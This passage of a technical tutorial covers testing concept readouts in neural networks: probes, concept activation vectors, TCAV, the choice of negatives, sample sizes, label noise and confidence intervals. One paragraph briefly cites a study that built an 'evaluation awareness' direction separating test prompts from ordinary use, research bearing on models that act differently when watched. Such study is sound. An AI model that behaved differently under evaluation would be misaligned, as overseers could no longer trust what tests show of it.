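| Texts with a related concept | Someone must list the neighbouring concepts and check borderline cases | The readout follows a neighbouring or broader concept | It follows a neighbour that nobody listed |
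| Matched texts | Someone must write or edit every one and check it | The readout follows topic, length, style or anything else the pair shares | It follows a side effect of the edit, or fires on unrelated texts |

Random negatives hardly need labels if the concept is rare. When 1 percent of a corpus gives medical advice, about one in 100 random texts will contain it, which causes little error. But most random negatives are too easy. Suppose the direction responds to anything medical, and 2 percent of the corpus is medical text without advice, such as news about a hospital merger. The direction will fire on about two of 100 random negatives, and this 2 percent false-alarm rate will make it look like an excellent detector of advice. If the negatives were 100 pieces of medical news instead, the false-alarm rate would be close to 100 percent.

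The best related negatives often come from the readout's mistakes. For the "cross walk" neuron, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) shows false alarms on images collected for "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant", which are all street scenes. A set of negatives showing kitchens and bedrooms would probably have produced far fewer false alarms. For medical advice, the obvious related negatives are medical text that gives no advice and advice about something else, such as tax or gardening. The two need separate results, because a direction for "medicine" would give false alarms on the first, while a direction for "advice" would give them on the second.

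A matched negative is a positive sample with the concept removed and as much as possible left unchanged. Linguists call the two samples a minimal pair. For example, "Take ibuprofen with food to protect your stomach" could become "My uncle takes ibuprofen with food to protect his stomach". The topic, the length and nearly all the words stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between the two readouts. Much of the variation between texts also cancels when we subtract one readout from the other. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), 16 such pairs were enough to build a direction contrasting evaluation with ordinary use. The prompts in each pair contained the same task and differed only in how they framed it. The paper then scored the direction on four separate datasets, which guards against a result that holds only for the wording of the pairs.

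But an edit rarely changes only one thing. The sentence about the uncle also drops the imperative and mentions a family member. If every pair is built this way, a direction that only detects commands will pass the test. To avoid this, some pairs can use the imperative on both sides ("take ibuprofen with food", "take the ibuprofen to Anna"), and others can give the advice without one ("people with ulcers should avoid ibuprofen"). If a language model writes the negatives, it should paraphrase the positives too, since otherwise the direction may just separate machine-written from human text.

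Matched negatives also stay close to the positives by design, so they can't show whether a direction fires on unrelated text, such as tax letters or football reports. A reasonable test would include both matched and unrelated negatives and report a separate false-alarm rate for each. A pooled rate mostly depends on how many of the easier, unrelated negatives the tester included.

### Positives that share only the concept

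Positives should have as little as possible in common apart from the concept, and this matters more than how many there are. For a rough calculation, suppose there are 100 incidental properties, such as formal style, British spelling or a dose in every paragraph, and each source of texts has a one-half probability of having each property. If all the positives come from one source, they share about 50 of these properties, whether there are 20 texts or 20,000, and each shared property is a rival explanation for the result. With five independent sources, all the positives share about three properties (100/32), and with ten, probably none. Ten texts from ten sources therefore eliminate more rival explanations than 10,000 texts from one. Real sources are less independent because, for example, health websites resemble one another, so the number of rival explanations falls more slowly as sources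 are added.

However varied the positives are, they will share some properties besides the concept. Medical advice is always about health, for example, so only negatives that discuss health without giving medical advice can separate the two. A property shared by all the positives and all the negatives is less of a problem. If every text is in English, English can't explain the difference between the groups, but the result may not hold in French.

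Variety also helps only if the hit rate is checked separately for each source. A direction that detects 95 percent of 80 leaflets and 20 percent of 20 forum posts has an overall hit rate of 80 percent, which looks fine even though the direction misses most casual advice.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the results depend on the set of samples. They tested one scene-recognition network with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20K with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103. They used each set to label the same 123 neurons, based on the overlap between neuron and concept. Sixty neurons received very different labels from the two sets. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one set usually scored below the standard threshold of 4 percent overlap on the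 other, which suggests that most of these neurons were not simply responding to both concepts.

They also fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors worked well on the data they came from, with an average AUROC above 0.85. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Some of this may be estimation noise, since two vectors fitted to different parts of one collection would not match perfectly either. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the make-up of the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20K images. A vector for "dog" separates dogs from everything else in its collection, and the two collections contain different things.

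They advise using samples that resemble the model's training data. This makes sense for describing how the model behaves on its usual inputs. It can be the wrong choice for deciding which of two correlated concepts a readout follows, because these samples will have many of the same correlations as the training data.

### Testing a proposed concept on new samples

A researcher who finds a concept by looking at the images that most activate a neuron needs different images to test it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate these test images in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. Their method keeps only neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times the median, so that each has a distinctive response to explain. It takes the 20 images that activate such a neuron most, crops them to the active region and sorts the crops into clusters. A model that matches images with text then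 proposes two concepts for each cluster. An image generator creates new images of each concept, and the method counts how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of the original images do.

For neuron 162 in one network, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Newly generated images of each concept separated the two, because the neuron passed the threshold on 26 percent of the beards and 98 percent of the coats.

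In a network called ResNet-50, the average rate was 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for the best earlier method. But the procedure discards concepts that score below the initial average and then recomputes the average from the rest, which is bound to raise it. Without the verification step, the rate was 73 percent, still well above the earlier method's.

The test generates only pictures that show the concept. Only 1 percent of ordinary images pass its threshold, so a pass rate of 98 percent is far above chance. But a neuron for "fur" or "dog" would also fire on nearly every picture of a curly coat. Ruling those out would require pictures of smooth coats, or of curly wool on a sheep. The generated pictures also all come from one generator and one phrase, which limits their variety. On a network trained with satellite images, which look very different from the generator's pictures, the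 average pass rate fell to 75 percent.

### Scores that overlook wrong labels

Even with good samples, some scores barely change when the proposed concept is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores with two tests, both starting from a label that fits a neuron well. In the missing-labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it, as if someone had described a neuron for cats as "black cats". In the extra-labels test, they added the label to enough random other inputs to double the number that had it, as if someone had described a neuron for dogs as "animals". A usable score should fall in both tests.

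To see what happens, take 10,000 texts of which 100 give medical advice, and a direction that fires on exactly those 100.

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

As with the imagined pets neuron, the hit rate doesn't reveal that a concept is too narrow, and precision doesn't reveal that one is too broad. Accuracy hardly changes in either case, because 9,800 or more of the texts neither have the label nor make the direction fire. AUROC hardly changes when the labels are missing, because the 50 advice texts now counted as negatives are outnumbered by 9,900 others.

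Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern on real neurons in image and language models. They counted a score as passing if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of neurons in every version of the tests. When they removed labels, the hit rate fell for 46 percent of neurons, AUROC for 53 percent and accuracy for 24 percent. When they added labels, precision never fell. (They again reverse the names of the scores, so the AUROC here is their "inverse AUC".) Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate) and the area under the precision-recall curve. One weakness of cosine similarity is that adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes it.

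Most of the failures occur with rare concepts. With 100 advice texts among 200, removing half the labels would lower AUROC from 1 to 0.83, a drop that is easy to notice. AUROC is therefore much safer in a test with balanced groups than in a search through a natural corpus. But no score can separate two completely confounded concepts, because concepts with identical labels get identical values on all 18 scores.

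Generated positives also lead to missing labels. Researchers usually compare them with an existing dataset and count everything in it as negative, although some of it has the concept. This doesn't affect the hit rate on generated samples, but it lowers the measured precision. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring the hit rate on generated samples and precision on existing data that people or a model have labelled, then combining the two in an F1 score.

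Choosing samples by their readout can make even a good score less reliable. To save money, several studies of language models take half their samples from the inputs that activate a neuron most and the other half at random. With 25 of each, correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test, because having so many top inputs makes it behave like precision. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons whose function they already knew. On a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1, correlation averaged 0.88 with the full dataset and 0.66 with the mixture of top and random inputs.

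## How many examples it takes to build the test

A single neuron is a ready-made readout, so researchers can use all their labelled samples to score it. They usually have to build a direction for medical advice from labelled texts first, so they need one set of samples to build the direction and another to score it.

### Why training samples can't score the readout

Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and we train a probe on 200 texts. The probe has one weight per activation, so we can get all 200 labels right by solving 200 equations with 4,096 unknowns. A solution exists unless some texts are near copies of each other. It would exist even if we had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, so a perfect score on the training texts is not evidence that the model has the concept. We have to test the probe on texts it wasn't trained on.

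A test text isn't fresh if the training set contains a closely related text. If one paragraph of a leaflet is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the probe can score well by using features specific to that leaflet. It is safer to split by source, with some websites used only for training and others only for testing.

Choosing the layer or the type of probe also requires its own samples, because the best option looks better than it is on the samples used to choose it. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, who studied how training data affects probes of image models, set aside a quarter of the training samples for tuning. They scored each probe on a separate test set of 100 to 1,000 images, half with the concept and half without. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the size of its training set, and a larger test set lets us measure that accuracy more precisely.

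A probe trained on the model's own training data might fail on new pictures, because the network might react differently to pictures it has already seen. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on traffic signs and synthetic pictures of trains by varying the share of the probe's training images that the network had also been trained on. The probes' accuracy hardly changed, even when the share was 100 percent. The researchers add that reuse could have effects that accuracy doesn't show.

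### Fitting a probe

The most common probe is logistic regression. It turns the activations $h$ of a text into a probability that the text has the concept:

$$p=\sigma(b+w\cdot h),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i\big[c_i\log p_i+(1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $c_i$ is the label of text $i$. The sum penalises confident mistakes. An advice text adds 0.11 to it if the probe gives the text a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probe gives it 0.1. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, the weights would grow forever whenever some direction separates the training texts perfectly, which, as we saw, nearly always happens with few texts and many activations. In de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' comparison of five types of probe, the regularised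 ones did better on average.

There are other ways to choose $w$. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the negatives from those of the positives. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this method that was on average 46 times faster than an SVM. It gives the same direction as a standard linear classifier if both groups are normally distributed and spread equally in all directions. Real activations don't meet these conditions, but on the seven image models where both FastCAV and the SVM finished, their average accuracies were within three percentage points of each other.

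When experts must label the examples, there can be few positives and very many activations per example. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, probed a Korean rainfall model for mechanisms such as rain along a weather front, using labels they compiled from meteorologists' reports. Each area of rain had 22,680 activations, so they used a form of regularisation that sets most weights to zero. They also tried a small neural network as a probe, but it had over 22 million weights. They describe calibrating the probes' probabilities by cross-validation on the test dataset and averaging the resulting probes, so any score on that dataset would be partly a training score.

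### From a probe to a TCAV score

A concept activation vector is the weight vector of such a classifier, scaled to length 1. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, along with the TCAV score and the example of stripes and zebras. For medical advice in a language model, the output of interest could be the score of "doctor" as the next word, instead of an image model's score for "zebra".

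1. Collect positive samples and random ones. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images per concept, found with a search engine.
2. Store the activations of one layer for all of them, fit a linear classifier and scale its weights to length 1. This gives the CAV, $v$.
3. Take a set of inputs from the class of interest, such as pictures of zebras, or health questions for the language model.
4. For each input, calculate how the output would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along $v$.
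5. Report the share of inputs for which the output would rise.
6. Repeat with new random samples, typically 500 times, and test whether the average share differs from 0.5.

If $g$ is the function that turns the layer's activations into the output, the change in step 4 is the sensitivity

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{g(h(x)+\epsilon v)-g(h(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla g(h(x))\cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla g$ lists how strongly the output reacts to each activation. With just two activations, a gradient of $(2,-1)$ and a CAV of $(0.6,0.8)$, the sensitivity is $1.2-0.8=0.4$, so this input counts as positive. The TCAV score is the share of such inputs in the set $X$:

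$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X: S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

Only the sign of a sensitivity matters, so 0.001 counts as much as 5. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size instead.

Step 6 is there because any set of images produces a CAV, even one picked at random. Kim and colleagues expected the scores of a meaningful concept to be consistent from one run to the next. With $s$ runs, an average score $\bar T$ and a standard deviation $d$ between runs, the t-test computes

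$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{d/\sqrt{s}}$$

and rejects the null hypothesis of 0.5 if $t$ is far enough from zero in either direction. They divided the significance threshold by two to allow for testing two hypotheses, and reported only CAVs that passed.

### How fast the direction settles

The earlier result that a CAV's variance falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random samples, is easiest to derive for the difference of averages. The positives are fixed, so their average $\bar x$ is a constant. Only the average $\bar z$ of the random samples varies, and

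$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x-\bar z)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_z}{N}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_z$ is the sum of the variances of all the activations across random samples. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that logistic regression and SVMs approach the same rate when $N$ is large.

They tested this on photographs, film reviews, census data used to predict income, and models that combine images with text. They varied $N$ from 10 to 300. For each value, they built 50 CAVs, each with its own draw of random samples, and added up the variances of the CAVs' components. They did all of this ten times. They conclude that the variance falls approximately as $1/N$ for every kind of data, model and classifier.

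The curves they fitted to their measurements, of the form $a/N+b$, give a more mixed picture. If $b$ were zero, going from 10 to 300 random samples would divide the variance by 30. This is what the fitted curves give for one layer of ResNet-50, an image model, and one layer of BERT:

| Method | Variance of the CAV divided by (ResNet-50) | Variance of the CAV divided by (BERT) | Standard deviation of one TCAV score at N = 300 (ResNet-50) | Standard deviation of one TCAV score at N = 300 (BERT) |
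|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 21 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| SVM | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Only the difference of averages comes close to 30. With the SVM, the default in the original TCAV software, 30 times as many random samples reduce the variance by less than half. The theorem is about large $N$, and 300 may be too few for it to apply. Random choices in training may also contribute, since Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that the usual SVM software gives different results on identical data. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the starting point of training made little difference, but they tested this only for logistic regression on the income data.

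They also ran the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model, and report the same downward trend in both layers they examined. The size of the variance depended on the layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of regularisation, so they advise working out how many samples are needed for each new model.

### Why the TCAV score stays noisy

With logistic regression on BERT, a single TCAV score has a standard deviation of 0.15 even with 300 random samples. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is near zero and keeps changing sign. Suppose an input's true sensitivity is 0.1 and the measured sensitivity varies around it with a variance of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random samples. The measured sensitivity then has the right sign 62 percent of the time with 10 samples (a standard deviation of 0.32) and 96 percent of the time with 300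 (a standard deviation of 0.06).

Adding more inputs doesn't solve this, because they all share the same CAV. When the CAV shifts slightly, borderline inputs with similar gradients change sign together. If 30 percent of the zebra pictures are borderline and flip together, the score changes by 0.3, whether there are 100 pictures or 10,000.

It is less clear that the noise would persist however large $N$ gets. A sensitivity of exactly zero should be rare when activations vary continuously, and inputs with sensitivities close to zero settle eventually. The fitted curves for the difference of averages on BERT barely level off. Some of the remaining noise in the other two rows of the table probably comes from CAVs that haven't settled yet.

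Wenkmann and Garreau's practical advice depends on what the researcher wants. For a stable direction, for example to steer a model, they recommend the difference of averages with as many random samples as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random samples into several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. We can see why from the fitted curves. If one run with $N$ random samples has variance $a/N+b$, then splitting $R$ samples into $s$ runs of $R/s$ each gives an average score with variance

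$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{R/s}+b\right)=\frac{a}{R}+\frac{b}{s}$$

Splitting the samples into several runs and averaging the results leaves the first term unchanged and shrinks the second. With their BERT figures for logistic regression ($a=0.329$, $b=0.0226$) and 2,000 random samples, one large run has a standard deviation of 0.15, while the average of 20 runs of 100 samples has a standard deviation of 0.04.

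Using many tiny runs can make the score precise but wrong, even though this formula seems to favour them. If every input has a true sensitivity of 0.1, as in the example above, the correct TCAV score is 1. Runs with 10 random samples would average 0.62, however many runs there were, and runs with 300 would average 0.96. Noise in the CAV pulls the score towards 0.5, and averaging doesn't undo that. So each run has to be large enough that increasing $N$ further no longer changes the average score.

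### More runs don't add positives

All of these variances assume fixed positives. If we treat the $n$ positives as a random draw too, the variance of the difference of averages becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_x}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_z}{N}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ describes the spread of the positives. Suppose both groups are equally spread out and we have 30 positives and 300 random samples. Increasing the random samples to 3,000 lowers the total variance by 8 percent. Thirty more positives would lower it by 45 percent.

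In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of positives but drew random samples the same way. More positives generally made the CAV and the sensitivities more stable for all four kinds of data, while the TCAV score again behaved less predictably. But they drew the positives for each concept from a single pool, so the experiment can't show how much the CAV would change with positives from another source. They also note that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

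A CAV can therefore be very stable and point the wrong way. Suppose giving medical advice shifts a text's activations by a vector $a$ and formal style shifts them by a vector $f$, with the two vectors at right angles and equally long. If 90 percent of the positives are formal but only 40 percent of the random texts are, and almost none of the random texts give advice, the difference of averages approaches

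$$a+(0.9-0.4)f=a+0.5f$$

as the number of random texts grows. This is the contaminated readout from Klein's proof, which rises by half as much for formality as for advice. Extra random texts only make the 0.5 more exact. Logistic regression doesn't escape the problem. In Wenkmann and Garreau's proof, the positives enter the equations for the limiting direction only through their number and their average, so three casual texts among 27 formal ones have little influence on the result.

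Their language-model experiments may have such a contaminant. The positive examples were hand-picked adjectives, such as those with positive sentiment, and the random samples came from a pool of 50,000 texts in a film-review setting. If those texts were whole reviews, the direction could partly reflect the difference between lists of adjectives and ordinary prose. It would still stabilise as $N$ grows.

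Kim and colleagues saw the effect of particular positive examples when they built a CAV for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which they link to the suits and ties that CEOs may wear. They suggest using such rankings to find biases in the examples.

One remedy is to choose negatives so that 90 percent of them are formal too, which makes the $f$ term vanish. Kim and colleagues do something similar with "relative" CAVs, which separate a concept from related concepts, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random images. For medical advice, we could match formal positives with formal texts on other subjects, and casual positives with casual ones.

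The t-test can't detect a problem with the positives either, since all 500 runs use the same ones. More runs do make the test more sensitive, even though the researcher has collected no new advice texts. With a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, an average score of 0.52 gives $t=0.6$ after 20 runs, which is far from significant, but $t=3.0$ and a p-value of about 0.003 after 500 runs.

Even a meaningless concept can pass the t-test. Someone could call 30 random pictures a concept and compare them with other random pictures 500 times. By chance, the average of those 30 pictures differs a little from the overall average, and when the random sets are large, the CAV points in nearly the direction of that difference every time. If the zebra pictures have similar gradients, most of those gradients will have the same sign along the CAV in most runs, and the average score will be far from 0.5.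 The score really is consistent, but that is because every run reuses the same 30 pictures. Finding out whether "striped" does better than a random concept also requires drawing many sets of fake positives.

### How many labelled examples are enough

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues give the most systematic answer for probes. They probed eight image models for about ten concepts each. The models were trained on six datasets, including images of bird species, clothing and traffic signs. For concepts relevant to the model's task, such as a yellow belly for a model that identifies birds, the probes' accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 training samples. With 250 samples, the probes reached on average 97.3 percent of the highest accuracy measured.

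This percentage slightly overstates how well the probe does, because guessing already gets half the answers right. If the highest accuracy is 90 percent, 97.3 percent of it is 87.6 percent. That is 37.6 points above guessing out of a possible 40, or 94 percent.

Probes for concepts that were irrelevant to the model's task needed more samples and were still much less accurate. A proposed explanation is that a network is less likely to keep information it doesn't need. Testing for a concept the model is unlikely to have will therefore probably take more than 200 samples, and a poor probe trained on only 200 is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

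Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept. They varied the number of concept images and random images together for three image models, and found that accuracy stayed high with more than 60 of each. Using more random sets made the accuracy less variable but didn't change its average.

The two recommendations are closer than they look, because the 60 includes only images with the concept. Those come with 60 random images, for a total of 120, while de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' 200 samples include 100 with the concept. Separating pictures with a concept from random pictures may also be easier than separating birds with yellow bellies from other birds. Both figures are approximate, because they come from judging where a curve flattens.

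A simple model shows what else the number depends on. Suppose the activations vary equally in 100 independent directions with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages of the two groups are a distance $\delta$ apart. With $n$ training samples per group, a probe built from the difference of averages gets approximately this accuracy on fresh samples:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2/2}{\sqrt{\delta^2+200/n}}\right)$$

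where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. The term $200/n$ is the noise in the two averages, added up over the 100 directions. We can also calculate how similar two probes would be if we built each from its own samples, using the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

| Training samples per group | Accuracy, strong concept (δ = 3) | Similarity of two probes | Accuracy, weak concept (δ = 1) | Similarity of two probes |
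|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.05 |
| 30 | 87% | 0.57 | 57% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.82 | 61% | 0.33 |
| 500 | 93% | 0.96 | 66% | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 93% | 1 | 69% | 1 |

Accuracy for the strong concept is nearly at its limit with 100 samples per group. The weak concept has a lower limit and approaches it more slowly, as the irrelevant concepts did in the experiments. In both cases, accuracy levels off before the direction stabilizes. Thirty samples per group may be enough to show that the activations contain a strong concept, although a different 30 would give a noticeably different direction. So a researcher who wants to delete the direction or steer with it needs more samples than one who only wants to show that the concept is decodable.

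Real CAVs behave similarly. Schmalwasser and colleagues built CAVs from the same 60 concept images and different sets of 60 random images. On the image model EVA-02-L/14, average accuracy was 88 percent for SVM CAVs and 89 percent for difference-of-averages CAVs. But the average similarity between CAVs was only 0.22 for the SVM, compared with 0.68 for the other method. Both similarities would probably have been lower if the concept images had also varied.

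A network with more activations doesn't necessarily need many more examples. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained larger and smaller versions of the same networks and found that probes of the largest versions were 1.8 percent more accurate, while shrinking the networks reduced accuracy by 3.9 percent. The extra activations in a larger network may repeat information already in the others, so the number of directions in which they vary independently, 100 in the simple model, needn't grow with the network.

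Matched pairs can reduce the number much further. If the readouts of an advice text and its edited version have correlation $\rho$, the average difference over $n$ pairs has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$, compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ for unrelated texts. With a correlation of 0.9, 16 pairs are as informative as 160 unrelated texts per group. This may be why 16 minimal pairs were enough for the evaluation-awareness direction described earlier. Such pairs are easier to make for a language model than for an image model, so a careful test on text may need fewer examples than the figures of 60 and 200 from image models. A test that uses unmatched texts varying a lot in topic and style may need more.

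Since no number fits every case, it helps to measure how accuracy changes with the number of examples. For the medical-advice direction, one could train on 25, 50, 100 and 200 texts per group and check accuracy on the same fresh texts each time. One could also split the training texts in half by source, build a direction from each half and compare the two. If accuracy has levelled off but the two directions still differ a lot, there are enough texts to show that the concept can be decoded, but not to say which direction carries it.

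### Wrong labels

All these figures assume correct labels. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much errors matter by flipping the labels of randomly chosen training samples. With up to 500 samples and 20 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by an average of 9.3 percent of its original value. It fell much faster when more than 30 percent were flipped.

It is easy to see why probes tolerate random errors. If the groups are equally large and a share $\epsilon$ of the labels in each is wrong, the average of the texts labelled positive moves towards the true negatives and vice versa. The expected difference between the averages shrinks from $\mu_1-\mu_0$ to

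$$(1-2\epsilon)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

which is shorter but points in the same direction. With 20 percent errors, it is 0.6 times as long. The noise in the averages is at least as large as before, so it takes about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many samples to find the direction equally well. Random label errors are therefore a problem that more samples can fix, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

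Real labelling errors are seldom random. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled part of a well-known dataset of bird photographs for 11 attributes and found 18.2 percent of the original labels wrong. In 93.4 percent of these cases, the photograph was labelled as showing an attribute that wasn't visible. Since they had relabelled equal numbers of positives and negatives, about a third of the images labelled positive didn't show the attribute. Using the original labels instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 13.1 percent, more than 20 percent random errors did.

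They attribute the larger loss to the errors not being random and mostly affecting the positives. But they write that they used the original labels for both training and testing. If so, even a perfect readout would score only about 82 percent on the test samples, because every wrong label would count against it. The scoring alone could then explain a loss of this size, and the comparison with random errors in the training labels wouldn't be fair.

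Systematic errors are still likely to do more harm. Suppose a researcher labels every page of a health website as medical advice, but a third of the pages are hospital news. The average of the positives is then two thirds advice and one third hospital news, so the direction points partly towards text about hospitals. Labelling more pages of the website the same way would only estimate this mixture more precisely. Reading 100 of the pages and correcting their labels would improve the direction more than adding 10,000 unread pages.

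## How much confidence a given number of test samples gives

Suppose the medical-advice direction and its threshold are final, and we test them on a new set of carefully labelled texts. The direction fires on 18 of the 20 texts that give medical advice, a hit rate of 90 percent. If it had fired on 180 of 200, the hit rate would be the same, but we could be much surer that the true hit rate, over the whole population of such texts, is close to 90 percent.

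### Intervals for a hit rate

If the true hit rate is $p$ and the $n$ texts are independent, the measured rate $\hat p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. By the central limit theorem, $\hat p$ is roughly normally distributed when $n$ is large, so it lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ in about 95 percent of tests. We don't know $p$, so the usual method puts the measured rate in its place:

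$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 18 hits in 20, this normal interval runs from 77 to 103 percent, although no hit rate can exceed 100. For 20 hits in 20, it runs from 100 to 100, even though a direction that sometimes misses can still hit on all 20 texts.

Perfect scores are common in small tests. A direction with a true hit rate of 95 percent will hit all 20 texts in 36 percent of 20-text tests, and the normal interval from a perfect score excludes the true rate. The "95 percent" interval therefore contains the true rate in only 64 percent of such tests.

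Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this failure by drawing 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulating 200 tests of each at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Resampling a perfect record always gives another perfect record, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no sample size at which the normal interval becomes safe, because that depends on the case and better intervals are just as easy to compute.

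The Wilson interval keeps $p$ in the standard error. It contains every rate $p$ for which the measured rate lies within $z=1.96$ standard errors, and solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. For 18 hits in 20, the 95 percent interval runs from 68 to 99 percent. The lower end is the true hit rate at which a direction would get 18 or more hits in 2.5 percent of such tests, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get 18 or fewer hits in 2.5 percent of them.

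| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hits in 20 | 77–103% | 70–97% | 68–99% |
| 180 hits in 200 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 85–94% |
| 20 hits in 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 83–100% |

Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate in at least 95 percent of tests, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats all true rates as equally plausible before the test. For 18 hits in 20, both run from about 70 to 97 percent. For some true rates, though, the Wilson interval contains the rate in fewer than 95 percent of tests, so Clopper-Pearson is a reasonable choice when overstating the result would be a serious mistake.

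### Perfect records

If a direction's true hit rate is $r$, it will hit $n$ independent texts in a row with probability $r^n$. With a rate of 95 percent and 59 texts, that probability is 4.8 percent, and it is smaller still for any lower rate. So 59 hits without a miss support a hit rate above 95 percent at 95 percent confidence. In general, supporting a rate above $r$ takes

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

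hits without a miss.

| Hits without a miss | Hit rate they support, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 55% |
| 20 | above 86% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |
| 2,995 | above 99.9% |

Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, $n$ hits without a miss in a larger test support a rate of at least about $1-3/n$. These limits are one-sided and put the whole 5 percent risk of error on the low side, so they are a little higher than the lower ends of two-sided intervals. For 59 hits in 59, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 94 percent.

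The rule often rejects good readouts. A direction with a true hit rate of 99 percent has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 texts without a miss. A plan that allows one miss needs 93 texts to support the same claim of 95 percent, and a 99 percent direction passes it more often. But the tester has to choose the plan beforehand. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary interval's guarantee holds only for a number of samples set in advance, so planning for 59 texts, seeing a miss and then continuing to 93 isn't valid.

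### Choosing a margin before the test

To plan a test, we need a number of samples that is large enough whatever the hit rate turns out to be. Hoeffding's bound gives one. For $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 with a true average of $p$, the probability that the measured average is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

$$2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

The proof starts from the fact that, for any $\lambda>0$, the measured average exceeds $p$ by at least $\epsilon$ only if $e^{\lambda\sum(x_i-p)}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n\epsilon}$. A positive quantity with average $A$ reaches a value $B$ with probability at most $A/B$, and the average of this exponential is at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8}$ because the values lie between 0 and 1. The probability of such an error is therefore at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8-\lambda n\epsilon}$. This is smallest when $\lambda=4\epsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$.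 Errors in the other direction have the same bound, which gives the factor of 2.

Setting the bound to 5 percent and solving for $n$ gives $n=\ln(40)/(2\epsilon^2)$. A margin of 10 points requires 185 samples, 5 points requires 738, and 1 point requires 18,445. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' smallest test sets have 100 images, which guarantees a margin of 14 points for a single probe's accuracy. Their largest have 1,000, which guarantees a margin of 4 points.

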